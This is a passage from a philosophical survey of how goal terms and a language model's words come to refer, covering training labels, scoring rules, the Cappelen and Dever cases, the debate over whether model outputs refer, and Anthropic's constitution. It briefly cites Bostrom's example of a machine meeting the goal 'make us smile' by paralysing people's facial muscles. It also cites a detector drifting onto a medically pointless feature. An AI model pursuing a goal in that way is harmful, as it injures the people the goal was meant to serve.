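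What the output refers to then depends heavily on the details of the training. Suppose a programmer mistakenly labels as high risk three clients, A, B and C, who repaid their loans. One could say that the output refers to what the programmer meant, or to what the cases labelled high risk share, which is being either high risk or one of A, B and C.

The rule for scoring answers matters too. Suppose a client really is high risk, and one network gives this a probability of 0.01 while another gives it 0.001. The Brier score adds up the squared errors on both possible answers, giving penalties of 2 × 0.99² = 1.960 and 2 × 0.999² = 1.996. The log-loss score is −log₁₀ of the probability given to the truth, so the penalties are 2 and 3. Log-loss therefore penalizes extreme mistakes much more heavily. If bitcoin speculators are especially hard to assess, one rule might lead a network's output to mean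 "high risk" and the other "bitcoin speculator, or high risk for some other reason".

Cappelen and Dever would choose whichever reading gives the system's users the most knowledge. The answer then depends on how many speculators apply and whether the bank ever lends to them. This view is plausible for a tool, but it means the same network could refer to different things at two banks.

Their duck examples are about passing reference on. If a network in Oslo has learned from photographs of ducks and someone emails a copy to Austin, it would be odd to deny that the copy is about ducks too. The case is less clear if engineers take a network that recognises Pacific black ducks and use a description of an eider's colouring to adjust it until it picks out eiders. No eider served as a sample, and a description helped fix the reference, as with "Neptune".

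They also describe a cancer detector that continues to adjust its own categories after training, until it disagrees with many of the original labels. It might have become better than doctors at finding cancer. It might be sorting cases more usefully because "cancer" lumps different conditions together. Or it might have drifted to some medically pointless feature of the blood. The detector's goal survives in the first case, is redescribed in the second and is lost in the third. Doctors could not tell which had happened from the labels alone, so they would have to find out what became of the patients.

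Engineers can also change a goal without noticing. In another of Cappelen and Dever's stories, a bank trains a program to predict which borrowers will default, then retrains it to avoid the costliest mistakes. Suppose one applicant wants £1,000 and has a 30 per cent chance of defaulting, and another wants £500,000 and has a 5 per cent chance. The expected losses are £300 and £25,000, so the first training favours rejecting the small loan and the second favours rejecting the large one. The retrained program may make more mistakes about who will default, but its verdicts are arguably no longer about that. Finally, the bank rewards the program for the bank's overall financial health, and nobody then knows which feature of an application the program responds to. Cappelen and Dever doubt that the feature is "good for the bank", because being good for the bank explains why the program picks certain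 loans but not what those loans have in common.

The feature that a goal term refers to in an artificial system may have no name. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (Cappelen and Dever, 2024), a system investigating falling life expectancy finds a pattern in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a spell of high pressure, and no human category fits the pattern.

### Whether a language model's words refer

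Language models learn mostly from text, so any samples that fix the reference of their words would be other people's. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller compared such a model to a highly intelligent octopus that learns English by eavesdropping on people on land. The octopus could imitate their talk about coconuts without knowing what a coconut is.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue in *Do language models' words refer?* (2024) that the words in a model's training text have natural histories that link them to things in the world. In their example, Luke has read only the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". He can use the name to talk about Peano, although the sentence is false and he knows nothing else about him. If Luke doesn't need beliefs about Peano or experience of him to do this, a model may not need them either.

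Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, objects that a word's history doesn't determine its referent. History can explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to Putnam's XYZ, since there was no XYZ on Earth, but not why it doesn't refer to oxygen, which was present every time anyone pointed at water. Deferring to chemists seems to require the beliefs that Mandelkern and Linzen wanted to do without, because chemists, as Weisberg argued, use "water" differently for different purposes, and a speaker has to defer to the right use.

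This is the qua problem again, and it arises for people as much as for models. The first users of "water" solved it by meaning a liquid. Later speakers didn't have to solve it again, but in Kripke's account each of them does intend to use the word as the previous speaker did. Ostertag accepts that models' words could in principle refer if models can have such intentions, or if reference doesn't require them. He doubts that either condition holds.

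In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch assumes that models have no mental states and argues that training can still pass reference on to them, at least for names and for terms such as "water" that people attach to samples. If a random letter generator happened to print "Kripke was a philosopher", its output would not refer to Kripke, because no such process links it to him.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words need intentions behind them to have meaning. Suppose Sita thinks an animal is stuck in a window and says that a bat is stuck there, but the object is a cricket bat. Most people would call her statement false, so her intention must have determined which kind of bat she meant. A model that printed the same sentence would have no intention to determine this. They extend the argument to all words, because sounds and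 marks mean nothing until people adopt conventions for them, though they grant that readers can still learn truths from a model's output. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, also reply to Mandelkern and Linzen, taking the internalist position that meaning depends on what is in the mind.

Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that models can inherit reference but thinks that a chain of use doesn't explain how a model tells Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Rhee attributes this ability to numerical relations that training creates from human language, and calls the result a derivative form of reference.

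The dispute matters less for the goals people give a model than for the answers it produces. When a person tells a model to keep a cistern full of water, the instruction refers to water because the person has samples of water and intends to refer to it, even if nothing the model prints refers to water. Whether the model acts on the right liquid is a separate question. It could do so even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are correct, and fail to even if Koch is.

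### What the makers and users intended

Some philosophers trace a machine's content to what its training selected for, much as a state in a frog's brain represents flies because it helped the frog's ancestors catch them. A 2026 conference abstract, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, proposes looking instead at what people design, deploy and use the machine for. On this view, a chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function even if its training only rewarded it for predicting the next word. Its parts get their functions from what they contribute, whether or not anyone knows about them. For example, Roman builders wanted concrete that would last in seawater, and theirs did because of minerals that form fracture-resistant plates. Resisting fracture was the minerals' function even though the builders knew nothing about them.

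This gives a better account of mistakes. Suppose engineers want a machine to find diamonds but accidentally label some cubic zirconia, a manufactured lookalike, as diamond. The machine is malfunctioning when it collects zirconia, whereas it would be succeeding if the labels fixed its goal. However, designers, deployers and users may want different things, and the abstract doesn't rank them. Deciding what the machine should collect also doesn't change its behavior.

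### Examples and instructions

Engineers can give a machine a goal by rewarding it on examples, which is close to teaching a word by pointing. Suppose they reward it for choosing diamonds from trays in which every diamond is cut and every other stone is rough. The rewards fit "cut stone" as well as "diamond". Adding cut glass and zirconia as wrong choices would help, though no set of stones excludes every unwanted reading. Because this method needs no theory of diamond, new physics cannot leave the goal without a referent. But the method also gives no warning when a word refers to nothing. If judges had trained a machine to find witches using people convicted of witchcraft, it would have gone on picking out people who resembled them, even though none of them were witches.

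Written instructions that spell out conditions are close to descriptions. They fail if nothing meets the conditions, as when they specify indivisible carbon atoms, or if the wrong thing does. Pärnpuu discusses Nick Bostrom's example of the goal "make us smile", which a machine could achieve by paralysing people's facial muscles. By contrast, an instruction that uses only the word "diamonds" leaves the conditions to how people use that word. A model that has learned from chemists' and jewellers' writing can follow their usage in cases its instructor never considered.

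In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its AI model Claude, setting out the character and values it wants the model to have. In it, Anthropic explains that by words such as "good" and "ethical" it generally means whatever they normally mean. It acknowledges that this is simplest if everyday moral talk refers to something definite, and that ethics may instead be culturally contingent, indeterminate or systematically confused. Anthropic leaves the question open, reasoning that people can try to be good without answering it first.

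Deferring to ordinary use avoids a built-in definition that might later fit nothing, but the goal inherits any fault in the word. If Joyce is right about morality, "good" in its moral sense may refer to nothing, and deferring to ordinary speakers would not help. Ordinary use can also leave a case unsettled. Arbital's example is whether a chimpanzee is a person in the sense that matters to how we treat it. Researchers can measure its frontal cortex and test its use of language, but the results do not determine how much anyone should care about it. Where Claude's constitution is unclear, Anthropic asks Claude to choose the reading that makes the document most coherent, taking into account the text, the company's explanations and its broader intentions. The reference of a goal term then depends partly on what the makers meant, and they may never have considered the case, like the patron who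 ordered a jade cup.
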